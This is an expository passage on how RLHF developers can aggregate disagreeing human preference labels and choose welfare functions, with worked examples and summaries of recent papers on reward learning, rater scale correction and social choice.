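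Suppose two raters disagree about which of two answers to a question on medication is better. They may want different things, such as brevity and detail. One of them may have misread an answer, or only one may know enough pharmacology to spot a mistake. If they give scores, they may agree about the quality of an answer but use the scale differently, so that one gives it 90 and the other 70. Averaging their utilities makes sense only when the raters want different things. In the other cases, developers should correct the misreading, trust the rater who knows pharmacology, or adjust for how each rater uses the scale.

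Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels do not express a preference. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers that looked random. People construct other preferences on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for such labels by repeating a question later, rewording it or changing the order of the responses. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

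Such a filter can remove the wrong people. Suppose the developers in the chatbot example ask every rater about A and B twice and drop those who contradict themselves. Majority raters contradict themselves 39% of the time and minority raters 9%, because the majority has less at stake. The filter raises the minority's share of raters from 30% to 39%, but it also raises A's share of choices from 52.6% to 53.7%, because the majority raters who remain mostly chose A both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference. The developers cannot distinguish such a person from one with no preference by inconsistency alone.

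Consistency tests also miss raters who reliably answer a different question from the one the developers intended. For example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive will pass every consistency test, even if the developers meant informative.

### When averaging utilities is the wrong goal

The right way to handle a disagreement also depends on why the designers consult raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. In the evidence role, they provide information about a fact or about what a community prefers. In the authority role, they decide on behalf of the public, and their decisions carry weight even if nobody can show they are correct.

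| Role of the raters | Coyne's example | What a disagreement means | Does averaging utilities fit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Someone misjudged what the designers want | No, the designers' preferences settle it |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | Someone is wrong | No, knowledge should count, not stakes |
| Evidence about preferences | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | People differ, and developers want to know how | Yes, if the aim is to serve those people |
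| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Representatives disagree | Only if a fair procedure selects that rule |

The last column applies Coyne's distinction to welfare, which is not Coyne's subject. In the chatbot example, developers who treat labels as evidence about preferences should choose B. If the raters have authority, a majority vote for A may be legitimate even though it lowers average utility. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when the same people vote on many issues, because people who lose one vote can win another.

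Published projects mix these roles. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, describes alignment to the researchers' own preferences, and the company counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. This screening makes sense under extension, but under authority it would defeat the purpose by removing the people whose independent views are the reason for asking. Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, so that labels about accuracy are not aggregated with labels about tone. The methods below suit labels that serve as evidence about preferences.

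### Adjusting for how raters use a scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, proposes a correction for scores from raters who use the scale differently. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The method starts from a shared reward model $\hat r$ and assumes that rater $j$ gives response $i$ the score

$$s_{ji}=\alpha_j\,\hat r_{ji}+\beta_j+\varepsilon_{ji}.$$

The offset $\beta_j$ is the rater's baseline, the slope $\alpha_j$ describes how far the rater spreads scores out, and $\varepsilon_{ji}$ is noise. A separate regression for each rater gives unreliable estimates when the rater has supplied few scores. PEBS therefore moves each estimate towards the population average:

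$$\hat\alpha_j^{\text{shrunk}}=\omega_j\,\hat\alpha_j+(1-\omega_j)\,\alpha_{\text{pop}},\qquad \omega_j=\frac{\tau_\alpha^2}{\tau_\alpha^2+V_j}.$$

Here $\tau_\alpha^2$ is the variance of true slopes between raters and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. The formula for offsets has the same form. Suppose true baselines have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 20. After four scores, the sampling variance of a rater's baseline is 400/4 = 100, equal to the variance between raters, so ω is one half. If those four scores average 16 points above the pooled prediction, PEBS raises the rater's baseline by 8 points.

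Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. For 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting held-out scores fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points (8.58%). On PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, it fell by 9.66%. PEBS improved predictions once a rater had given about five scores, while separate regressions needed 20 before they stopped making predictions worse. Predictions became worse for 28.1% of raters. PEBS moves its estimates furthest towards the average for raters with few scores, so Raj recommends checking the results for minority raters when unusual views matter. The method also failed badly for two of four base models on HelpSteer2, where it adjusted for differences between prompts instead of raters.

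PEBS does not deal with conflicts of taste. As long as a rater's slope is positive, the adjusted scores rank responses in the same order as the shared reward model, so the correction left the accuracy of predicting which of two responses a rater prefers unchanged at 68.3%. The two types in the chatbot example would need slopes of opposite sign to be represented. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after shrinkage. This does not show that the raters agreed, because each slope covers all of a person's conversations, and conflicts over particular prompts can cancel out.

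Adjusting baselines alone achieved a 7.46% reduction, most of the total. But a baseline cancels out when one person compares two responses, so differences in baselines don't affect developers who collect only comparisons. Slopes do affect the differences between responses, but someone with twice the usual slope may use a wider part of the scale or may care twice as much, and the regression gives the same number in both cases.

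### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Shrinkage needs several scores from each known rater, but most preference datasets contain single, anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from such data. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved this for two responses and raters who never make mistakes, and Procaccia and colleagues had proved it for the Bradley–Terry model. The proof by Shirali and colleagues covers any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with utilities.

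A method succeeds here if it beats random guessing for every population. The number of comparisons it uses may depend on the average utilities but on nothing else about the raters. The simplest of the three proofs multiplies everyone's utilities by a number γ and adds indifferent raters until the original ones make up 1/γ of the population, which leaves average utilities unchanged. In the chatbot example, this construction gives the following populations:

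| γ | Population | Average gain from A | A's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% gain 1, 30% lose 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% |
| 10 | 7% gain 10, 3% lose 30, 90% are indifferent | −0.2 | 52.0% |
| 100 | 0.7% gain 100, 0.3% lose 300, 99% are indifferent | −0.2 | 50.2% |

As γ grows, the data look more and more like coin flips. The same happens if we start from a population in which A is better on average. A successful method would therefore have to rank A first more than half the time on coin-flip data and also rank B first more than half the time, which is impossible. The same argument applies to more than two responses, except that there are more rankings to guess from.

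This proof rules out methods that work with a fixed amount of data. The population with a uniform gain of 0.10 shows that unlimited data on A and B alone would not help either. Pairwise data can still narrow the possibilities. For instance, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use them in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* to infer what share of the population each group with different preferences could make up.

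Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask whether comparisons can reveal the whole distribution of utilities. They assume linear utilities with a vector β of slopes for each rater, as in the bluntness example. Suppose that half of the raters have slopes β and the other half have −β. If two responses differ in features by $X$, a random rater prefers the first with probability

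$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(X^\top\beta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-X^\top\beta)=\tfrac12,$$

because $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$. This holds for every pair of responses and every β, including β = 0. Two camps that want exactly opposite things therefore produce the same data as a population in which nobody cares, however many people the developers ask.

The average slope in the example is zero for every β, so the example does not show that average utility cannot be learned. A planner who only maximises average utility would lose nothing by mistaking the two camps for indifferent people, but the mistake matters to a planner who also cares how badly the worst-off group does.

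If utilities are linear, developers can in principle recover the average slope by comparing responses that hardly differ. For such pairs, the logistic curve is almost straight and the win rate is about $\tfrac12+\tfrac14X^\top\mathbb E[\beta]$, which depends only on the average slope. In the bluntness example, where the average slope is −0.2, the blunter of two responses that differ by 0.1 units wins 49.5% of comparisons, so it correctly loses. But the developers would need about 40,000 comparisons to distinguish 49.5% from 50% with reasonable confidence. If a few raters had much stronger preferences, the responses would have to be even closer.

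### Two labels from the same rater

A cheap addition to the data is a record of which labels come from the same person, even if nobody knows who that is. Shirali and colleagues use it to correct direct preference optimisation. Let Δ be a rater's gain from A over B and $\bar\Delta$ its average over raters. A Taylor expansion of the pooled win rate gives

$$\mathbb E[\sigma(\Delta)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

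Standard training leaves out the variance term, and Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kinds of estimator cannot learn it from anonymous data. It can be estimated from two labels per person. If all raters in the chatbot example had the same 52.6% chance of choosing A, a rater would choose A twice in a row 27.7% of the time. The actual rate is 37.5%, and the excess equals the variance of choice probabilities between raters. Dividing the excess by $\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2$ gives the approximate variance of utilities. The two labels can be about different pairs of responses, as long as a model trained on many such double labels can predict how a rater would answer the same question twice.

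In a simulation with three types of rater, standard training favoured responses near the middle type's favourite, although average utility was highest near the other two types' favourites. The corrected method favoured responses near those two favourites, and came closer to the optimal policy when the researchers made the correction stronger than the theory suggests.

The correction makes the error in the chatbot example larger. With exact probabilities and the theoretical strength, it raises A's score relative to B from 0.10 to 0.17, but the right value is −0.2. The pooled fit is wrong here because a few people lose a lot, and the variance does not show whether the extreme raters gain or lose. Three independent answers from each rater to the same question would be enough to recover the shares and choice probabilities of two types, and hence the average. In practice, people remember their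 earlier answers, so their answers to a repeated question would hardly be independent.

### A label from every type

Developers who know the types can collect one label from each type on every pair. Shirali and colleagues show how to learn average utility from such data when the types are equally large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z)=e^z$. If $K$ raters, one from each type, judge the same pair, then

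$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})}=\prod_{u=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_K}.$$

Unanimous panels therefore choose A with probability $\sigma(K\bar\Delta)$, which depends only on the average gain. The method trains on these panels and discards the rest.

In the chatbot example, a panel would have seven majority raters and three minority raters. Their gains from A add up to 7 − 9 = −2, so 88% of unanimous verdicts correctly favor B. However, only about one panel in 10,000 is unanimous, so the developers would have to pay for roughly 100,000 labels to get one usable comparison.

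Changing the loss function would not avoid this waste. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no loss that trains the policy directly can recover the optimal policy unless it discards every pair on which the types disagree.

They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with new labels from three simulated rater types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model ordered 89.6% of test pairs in line with average utility, and the new loss raised this to 93.9%. For policies trained directly, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers redrew the three labels for each pair until all three agreed, so the new method had as many training pairs as the old one but used more labels. With equal numbers of labels, the gain would be smaller and might disappear.

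Developers who know the types can avoid the waste by fitting one reward model per type and averaging the scores. In the chatbot example, the separate fits give A a lead of 1 for the majority and −3 for the minority, for a weighted average of −0.2. This method uses every label, but developers have to train and store several models.

### A choice among three responses

Asking each person to pick the best of three responses can reveal a conflict even if nobody records who answered. Return to the population with slopes β and −β. Suppose a unit of bluntness is worth 2 to one half and −2 to the other, and three responses have bluntness −1, 0 and 1. Both camps choose the middle response with probability

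$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2}+e^{-2}}\approx 12\%,$$

whereas indifferent people would choose it 33% of the time. Each camp goes to its own extreme, which leaves a visible gap in the middle.

Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 theorem by the econometrician Jeremy Fox and others, which shows that choices among three or more options identify the full distribution of slopes, given unlimited raters who each make one choice. The features must vary continuously around zero, the distribution must not have too many extreme slopes, and raters' slopes must be independent of the responses they see. The last condition fails when people write their own prompts, because their questions often reflect what they want. Asking many people about the same three responses would not be enough either, because the method relies on how choices change with the features. Identification also requires unlimited data, so the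 dilution argument above still applies to any fixed number of three-way choices.

Another simulated test used three personalities, two of them exact opposites. An algorithm sorted raters into types while training a model for each type. With two options, the best of these models predicted the opposite personalities' choices with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy, barely better than chance. With three options, both figures rose to 58.4%, while accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on the true types reached 71% to 77%, so adding a third option closed only a small part of the gap. A third option also requires each rater to read another response.

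### Ratings in money

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) measured the size of preferences directly by asking labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. Labellers reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better response. The stated amount was 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error message and 0.13 for a slightly better explanation of "nuclear family". A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices, though the second model had no data on amounts to learn from.

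Whitfill and Slocum want to learn the preferences of a single developer who has to trade off improvements on different prompts, so it hardly matters that a rich labeller might offer more than a poor one for the same benefit. To make labellers comparable, they divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. In a welfare analysis, this step would be a major decision. If it scaled the minority's loss from 3 to 1, A would raise average utility by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and replace B as the better response.

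### Recorded identities

If developers know who gave each label, they can estimate each rater's utilities separately. Chidambaram and colleagues note that even two-way comparisons suffice for this, but each rater must answer more of them as the number of parameters in the reward model grows. Nobody can answer enough for a large model, so developers have to group raters or use some raters' answers to help estimate the utilities of others.

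Identities also allow developers to correct a pooled model by changing the mix of labels. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a condition for the pooled models that developers can reach in this way. On each question $z$, the model's predicted win rate $\hat p(z)$ for the first response must be a weighted average of individual choice probabilities:

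$$\hat p(z)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}s_n(z)\,p_n(z).$$

Here $p_n(z)$ is the probability that person $n$ picks the first response, and $s_n(z)$ is that person's share of the labels on the question. With anonymous data every share is $1/N$, so developers have nothing to adjust. In the chatbot example, the pooled fit reaches the correct score of −0.2 if A wins 45% of comparisons, which happens when minority raters supply 41% of the labels on that pair instead of 30%. But developers must already know the utilities to calculate this percentage, and each pair may need a different one.

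### Is one rater's 3 the same as another's?

Every remedy so far, except money ratings, infers the size of a gain from how consistently people choose. The standard model, as described in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, adds random noise with the same spread to every rater's utilities. Choices then reveal utilities in units of that noise. If rater $i$ has noise of scale $\tau_i$, their choices depend only on $u_i/\tau_i$, so no number of comparisons can separate $u_i$ from $\tau_i$.

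Suppose the minority raters in the chatbot example are more careful, with half the noise of the majority and a true loss of 1.5. They still choose A 5% of the time, so the choice data look the same as before. But A now changes average utility by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = +0.25, which makes it the better response. Even with perfect records of who chose what, we couldn't tell which response has the higher average utility.

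The shape of the noise also matters. Halpern and colleagues point out that the logistic curve is only one possible link between utilities and choices. With a normal curve, choice rates of 73% and 5% imply that the minority's stake is 2.7 times the majority's, instead of 3 times with the logistic curve. B is better on average only if this ratio exceeds 7/3, or about 2.3, so the normal curve leaves a smaller margin.

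Whitfill and Slocum object to inferring the intensity of preferences from choice frequencies. Almost everyone prefers text without an obvious spelling mistake to text with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important because their win rates are equally close to 100%. Whitfill and Slocum add that most pairs in real datasets have only one label, so nobody can observe a choice frequency for them.

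*ResponseRank* (2025) answers the last point. Neural networks generalise across similar pairs, so single labels can stand in for repeated ones, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the resulting frequencies into differences in utility. Ordinary training can therefore learn something about strength of preference. This does not help with the spelling mistake, where frequencies are close to 100% and reveal little about importance, or with raters whose noise differs.

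Economists have not solved the problem of how to compare people's utilities either. *Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities* (2020) notes that adding up utilities assumes differences in utility are comparable between people. A standard way to measure a person's utility is to observe their choices between lotteries, but these choices reflect attitude to risk as well as strength of preference. The paper instead assumes that people can rank improvements by how much they want them, and that others can compare these rankings between people. This is a weaker assumption than a common unit of utility, but it still requires comparing one person's preferences with another's.

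Developers therefore have to choose a common scale and justify it. Assuming equal noise across raters is a convenient default, but it would be more convincing if developers could test it, for example by checking whether the raters who choose most consistently also report the largest stakes or have simply spent more time reading.

### Choosing the raters

Even an exact average over the raters may be wrong for the people the model will affect, because the raters may differ from them. Survey researchers correct for this with post-stratification, and *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) adapts the method to annotators. The adapted method sorts annotators into groups and gives each member of group $s$ the weight $P_s/S_s$, the group's share of the population divided by its share of the annotators.

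Suppose only 15% of the chatbot's raters belong to the minority, compared with 30% of its users. A then wins 62.9% of comparisons. Giving minority raters a weight of 2 and majority raters a weight of 0.82 brings the figure back to 52.6%. The weighted sample is representative, but A still wins, because a minority rater's loss of 3 moves the win rate only about twice as far as a majority rater's gain of 1. Reweighting to population shares corrects the makeup of the sample but doesn't change the aggregation rule.

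The weights also depend on grouping people by characteristics that developers can observe, such as age and education. In Raj's PRISM analysis, six characteristics including age, region and political orientation explained almost none of the differences in how people used the scale. Only gender had a statistically reliable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variance in baselines. Demographics may explain more of the differences in taste, but developers would have to check this before relying on such weights.

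Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrow a procedure from citizens' assemblies. An algorithm draws a panel by lottery from PRISM's raters, subject to quotas for seven characteristics that match the adult population of the United States. Among the lotteries that meet the quotas, it chooses one that makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible. The researchers then train either on the 145 panel members alone, or on all raters with weights equal to their probability $\pi_i$ of selection. In both versions they first average each rater's loss over that person's comparisons, so that people who label more do not count for more. The two objectives agree in expectation:

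$$\mathbb E_S\Big[\tfrac1k\sum_{i\in S}L_i\Big]=\tfrac1k\sum_i\pi_iL_i,$$

where $S$ is the panel, $k$ its size and $L_i$ the average loss on rater $i$'s comparisons.

They fine-tuned Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters and judged them against 75 principles that a representative US group had produced in an earlier project. Models trained on the panel alone performed best, and weighted training on all raters beat unweighted training. The panel and weighted objectives agree in expectation, so a better target cannot explain why the panel did better than weighting. The main experiments drew only one panel, so its lead may be due to the particular 145 people selected. Some of them lived outside the United States because the quotas covered demographics but not residence. The quotas also match each characteristic separately, so the panel could have the right number of young people and of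 graduates but the wrong number of young graduates.

### Deciding whose labels to buy

A fixed budget raises a further question, because labels from some people are worth more than labels from others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study developers who use a language model to guess most labels and ask people about the rest. The model guesses some people's preferences better than others', so without correction the training data represent some people poorly. The method, called WAPA, chooses a set $S$ of questions to maximise

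$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i(S)+\varepsilon)^\rho}{\rho},$$

where $U_i$ measures how accurately the labels represent person $i$, $w_i$ is a priority weight set by the developers, ε is a small constant and ρ is a number not above 1. (At ρ = 0, a logarithm replaces the power.) Each step buys the label with the largest estimated gain, which is roughly the expected reduction in error times $w_i(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$. With ρ = 1, accuracy is worth the same for everyone with the same weight. With ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, the values in their main experiments, an equal improvement counts 56% more for someone at 0.8 than for someone at 0.9.

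The weights strongly affected whose labels the method collected. With ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a random tenth of people gave that group over a third of the budget and raised the accuracy of its labels by 9 to 10 percentage points. Accuracy fell slightly on average and for the worst-represented people. Lowering ρ to −5 recovered part of these losses but left the favoured group worse off than with ρ = 1.

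Little of this carried over to the trained models. Using human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average predictive accuracy between training only on guesses and training only on true labels. But in the two datasets where the researchers varied the priorities, doing so changed no measure of accuracy for people seen in training by more than 0.13 percentage points. Choosing WAPA over random selection made a difference of at least 0.37 points. In these tests, finding the wrong guesses mattered more than deciding whose to fix first. The training experiments used synthetic profiles with synthetic preferences, so results with real raters may differ.

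The welfare in this objective also differs from a planner's because $U_i$ measures how well the labels predict a person's choices. A wrong label therefore counts the same however much that person has at stake. Developers could raise $w_i$ for people with more at stake, but they would need to know the stakes before buying the labels.

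## Choosing a welfare function and the weight of each group

Even if the developers overcome these difficulties and know what each group gains or loses from each response, they still have to decide how much a gain for one group counts against a loss for another. Adding up utilities is one option among several, and the choice can change which response ranks highest even when the utilities stay the same.

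Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of readers, who differ in how long they like a summary to be.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility for group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries tie for the highest average utility. A pooled reward model ranks medium first instead, because medium wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" and treat it as a defect. But a short summary has zero utility for two thirds of the readers, and a planner who cares about those readers may also prefer medium.

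### Six welfare functions

Let $s_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population and $u_g(y)$ its utility from response $y$. Weighted average utility is

$$W(y)=\sum_g s_g\,w_g\,u_g(y),$$

where $w_g$ is the group's welfare weight. If every weight is 1, this is plain average utility.

Two other functions weight people by their position instead of their group. Line everyone up from worst off to best off under response $y$, and let $Q_y(r)$ be the utility of the person a fraction $r$ of the way along the line. In 2021 the econometricians Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov proposed choosing treatments by a rank-dependent welfare function, which gives more weight to people nearer the bottom. A standard case is Gini welfare,

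$$W_{\text{Gini}}(y)=\int_0^1 2(1-r)\,Q_y(r)\,dr.$$

This welfare function equals the average utility of the worse off of two people drawn at random. With three equal groups, the worst-off group gets 5/9 of the weight, the middle group 3/9 and the best-off group 1/9. A short summary therefore scores 4/9 (about 0.44), and a medium one scores 1.

Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, ignore the top of the line altogether and average over the worst-off share α:

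$$W_\alpha(y)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha Q_y(r)\,dr.$$

With α = 1 this is average utility, and as α approaches zero only the worst-off person counts. Medium summaries win for any α below 8/9, so a planner who disregards only the best-off 12% of readers would choose them. The function also guards against a mismatch between the people in the data and the people served, because it equals the lowest average utility over all populations in which no kind of person is more than 1/α times as common as in the data. In the 70/30 example, a planner who sets α = 0.5 is prepared for the 30% group to make up as much as 60% of the people served.

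Zambrano (2025), in *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment*, evaluates treatments by an inequality-averse equivalent outcome, the level that would be equally good in the planner's eyes if everyone had it:

$$ee(y)=f^{-1}\Big(\sum_g s_g\,f(u_g(y))\Big).$$

The function $f$ is increasing and concave, so an extra unit of utility counts for less the more a person already has. With $f(u)=\sqrt u$, a short summary is as good as giving everyone a utility of 0.44. This matches the Gini welfare only by coincidence. More generally, with $f(u)=u^p$, the planner prefers a medium summary when $p$ is below 0.79.

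As $p$ approaches 0, this formula turns into Nash welfare, the weighted geometric mean

$$W_{\text{Nash}}(y)=\prod_g u_g(y)^{s_g}.$$

As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it turns into maximin over groups, $W_{\min}(y)=\min_g u_g(y)$, which looks only at the worst-off group.

| Welfare function | Short or long | Medium | What must be comparable between people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | Sizes of gains and losses |
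| Gini | 0.44 | 1 | Who is worse off, and sizes of gains and losses |
| Worst-off half | 0 | 1 | Who is worse off, and sizes of gains and losses |
| Equivalent outcome, $f(u)=\sqrt u$ | 0.44 | 1 | Utility levels, measured from a common zero |
| Nash | 0 | 1 | Nothing, but each person needs a meaningful zero |
| Maximin | 0 | 1 | Who is worse off |

Even a small concern for the worst off can change the choice that average utility would give. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) studies planners who evaluate an outcome by the least favourable set of welfare weights they consider reasonable. In a simple case, the planner takes a weighted average of mean and minimum utility, with weight ρ on the minimum. A short summary then scores (1 − ρ) × 1.33, so a medium one wins once ρ exceeds one quarter.

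The pooled model agrees with five of these six functions here, but it gives no extra weight to the worst off. It picks medium because a difference of 3 units shifts a rater's choices only about twice as much as a difference of 1. The two groups that gain 1 from medium over short therefore narrowly outweigh the group that loses 3. In the 70/30 example, the same compression of large differences works against the minority.

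A policy can also mix responses, and under some welfare functions a mixture scores highest. If we apply Nash welfare to each group's expected utility, the best policy writes a medium summary two thirds of the time, a short one a sixth of the time, and a long one a sixth of the time. Expected utility is then 1.33 for groups 1 and 2 and 0.67 for group 3, which gives a geometric mean of 1.06, compared with 1 for always writing a medium summary. Under maximin, the best policy is still to write a medium summary every time, because group 3 gains nothing from the other lengths.

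### What comparisons cannot supply

Preference data contain only some of the information listed in the last column of the table. Even the sizes of gains are comparable between raters only under an assumption about noise, as explained in the previous section. Nash welfare doesn't need this assumption, because doubling all of group 1's utilities multiplies the welfare of every response by the same factor without changing the ranking.

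But Nash welfare depends on where each rater's zero utility is set, and comparisons do not reveal this. Suppose we add a constant $c$ to every utility in the summary example, which would change nobody's choices. The product of the three utilities is then $c^2(c+4)$ for a short summary and $(c+1)^3$ for a medium one. The medium summary has the higher product when $c$ is small, but the short one does once $c$ exceeds about 3.3. When $c$ is very large, Nash welfare ranks responses almost exactly by their average utility.

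Developers who have only rankings face a harder problem, since they know neither the levels of raters' utilities nor the sizes of the differences between them. In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) study which voting rule does best on average in that case. They assume that voters draw their utilities independently from a distribution that treats all options alike, and prove that with many voters the best rule gives each option a fixed number of points for each position in a voter's ranking. For the family $f(u)=u^p$, the points for position $k$ are the expected value of $(u^p-1)/p$, where $u$ is a voter's utility for the option they rank $k$-th. For Nash welfare, the points are the expected value of $\log u$.

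With three options and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives first, second and third place 1, 0.5 and 0 points under average utility, which is the Borda count. Under Nash welfare it gives 1, 0.67 and 0, so coming last hurts an option more. The result is a theorem about elections whose assumptions exclude the 70/30 population, where preferences follow a fixed pattern. With only two responses, every such rule picks the one the majority prefers, so A would win.

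### Arguments for adding up utilities equally

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for adding up utilities. Suppose that each person and the planner rank lotteries by expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone affected is. Harsanyi proved that the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses this theorem to justify considering only weighted sums when aligning a model.

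If the planner is indifferent whenever everyone else is, the planner's utility can depend only on the list of personal utilities. The rest of the proof uses a coin toss between two outcomes, which gives each person, and also the planner, the average of their utilities for those outcomes. The planner's utility must therefore preserve averages, which makes it a linear function of the personal utilities plus a constant. The setting suits language models because a policy is a lottery over responses.

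The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a planner may care about giving people a fair chance. In the summary example, always writing short summaries gives the three groups 0, 4 and 0, while tossing a coin between short and long gives them 2, 2 and 0 on average. Both policies average 1.33 across the groups, so Harsanyi's planner must be indifferent between them, but many people would find the coin toss fairer. A chatbot that tossed the coin for each of millions of prompts would give the first two groups more than a chance, because each would actually get the summary it likes about half the time.

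Harsanyi's theorem also does not determine the weights. Equal weights require both the further premise that it makes no difference which person gets which utility and a common unit for measuring each person's utility.

Shirali and colleagues reach weighted sums by a different route, which concerns reward learning directly. They consider formulas that turn the rater types' utilities from a response into one score, and ask which formulas rank responses the same way for all utilities that fit the comparison data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to all of one group's utilities leaves every choice probability unchanged. If we add 5 to the utilities of groups 2 and 3, the data look the same as before, but the table becomes:

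| | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Group 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 4.67 | 4.33 | 4.67 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Maximin, Nash and Gini welfare now pick long instead of medium. Average utility still ties short and long, because the constants add the same amount to every response's average. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the formula must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. An increasing function of such a sum would rank responses the same way. The result rules out maximin and Nash welfare if comparisons are the only evidence.

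The theorem limits what developers can infer from comparisons, but it does not show that maximin is unjust. Developers who have other evidence of how well off people are, such as their income or health, could use that evidence to set the constants. Developers could also measure each utility as a gain over a reference response, which makes the constants cancel. The theorem does not cover this formula because it uses utilities from two responses at once.

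Maximin over gains has a serious drawback, however, because it keeps the reference response whenever every change from it hurts some group. If short is the reference, medium lowers group 2's utility by three units and long lowers it by four, so maximin keeps short. It also keeps long if long is the reference, and medium if medium is. Regret instead compares utilities with each group's own best response, which also removes the constants. Regret is discussed further in the section on serving several groups with one policy.

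The affine theorem also permits unequal weights. Shirali and colleagues argue for equal weights, saying that counting people unequally needs a strong justification and is rare in practice. It may be rare as a stated policy, but pooled reward models routinely weight people unequally, as in the bluntness example.

### Priority for the worse off and protection for minorities

One justification for unequal weights is that a gain matters more to someone who has less. The philosopher John Rawls held that social institutions should make the least advantaged group as well off as possible. Fan and colleagues illustrate the danger of ignoring this with a hypothetical diabetes drug that helps the many patients at low risk and harms the few at high risk. Maximising the average could mean prescribing it to nearly everyone. In data from a large US trial of job training, they find that rules aimed at the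 average or at the bottom 80% can leave the bottom quarter much worse off. Rules aimed at the bottom 25% or 30% did reasonably well on a range of welfare measures.

These examples concern health and income, which affect a person's whole life. Getting little from a medium-length summary does not make a reader badly off in that sense. The case for giving priority to the worse off in chatbot responses is therefore strongest when the response itself affects something important, as when low-income students miss information about the Pell Grant.

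Even when worse-off groups should get priority, how much they should get may depend on circumstances. Echenique and colleagues observe that hospitals normally treat the sickest patients first, but in a catastrophe start with those most likely to survive. Their paper characterises welfare functions that follow this pattern, moving closer to average utility as overall welfare falls and closer to maximin as it rises. It also characterises functions with the opposite pattern, which they find in governments that moved school spending towards vulnerable pupils during crises.

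Protecting minorities is a separate aim from helping the worst off, because a minority can be better off than the majority. Suppose that in the 70/30 example response B gives each majority member a utility of 2 and each minority member 10, while A gives them 3 and 7. Maximin and Nash welfare now both choose A, although it lowers each minority member's utility by 3. Protecting this minority would need a different justification, such as that it loses on nearly every prompt.

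Developers can offer such protection by setting a floor under each person's or group's utility. *Algorithmic Impact* proves what this does to the weights when utilities are linear in features of the response. The best policy that respects the floors also maximises a weighted sum in which person $n$ has the weight

$$w_n+\eta_n,$$

where $\eta_n$ is zero unless person $n$'s floor is binding. Maximin is the special case in which the floor is as high as it can be while everyone can still reach it.

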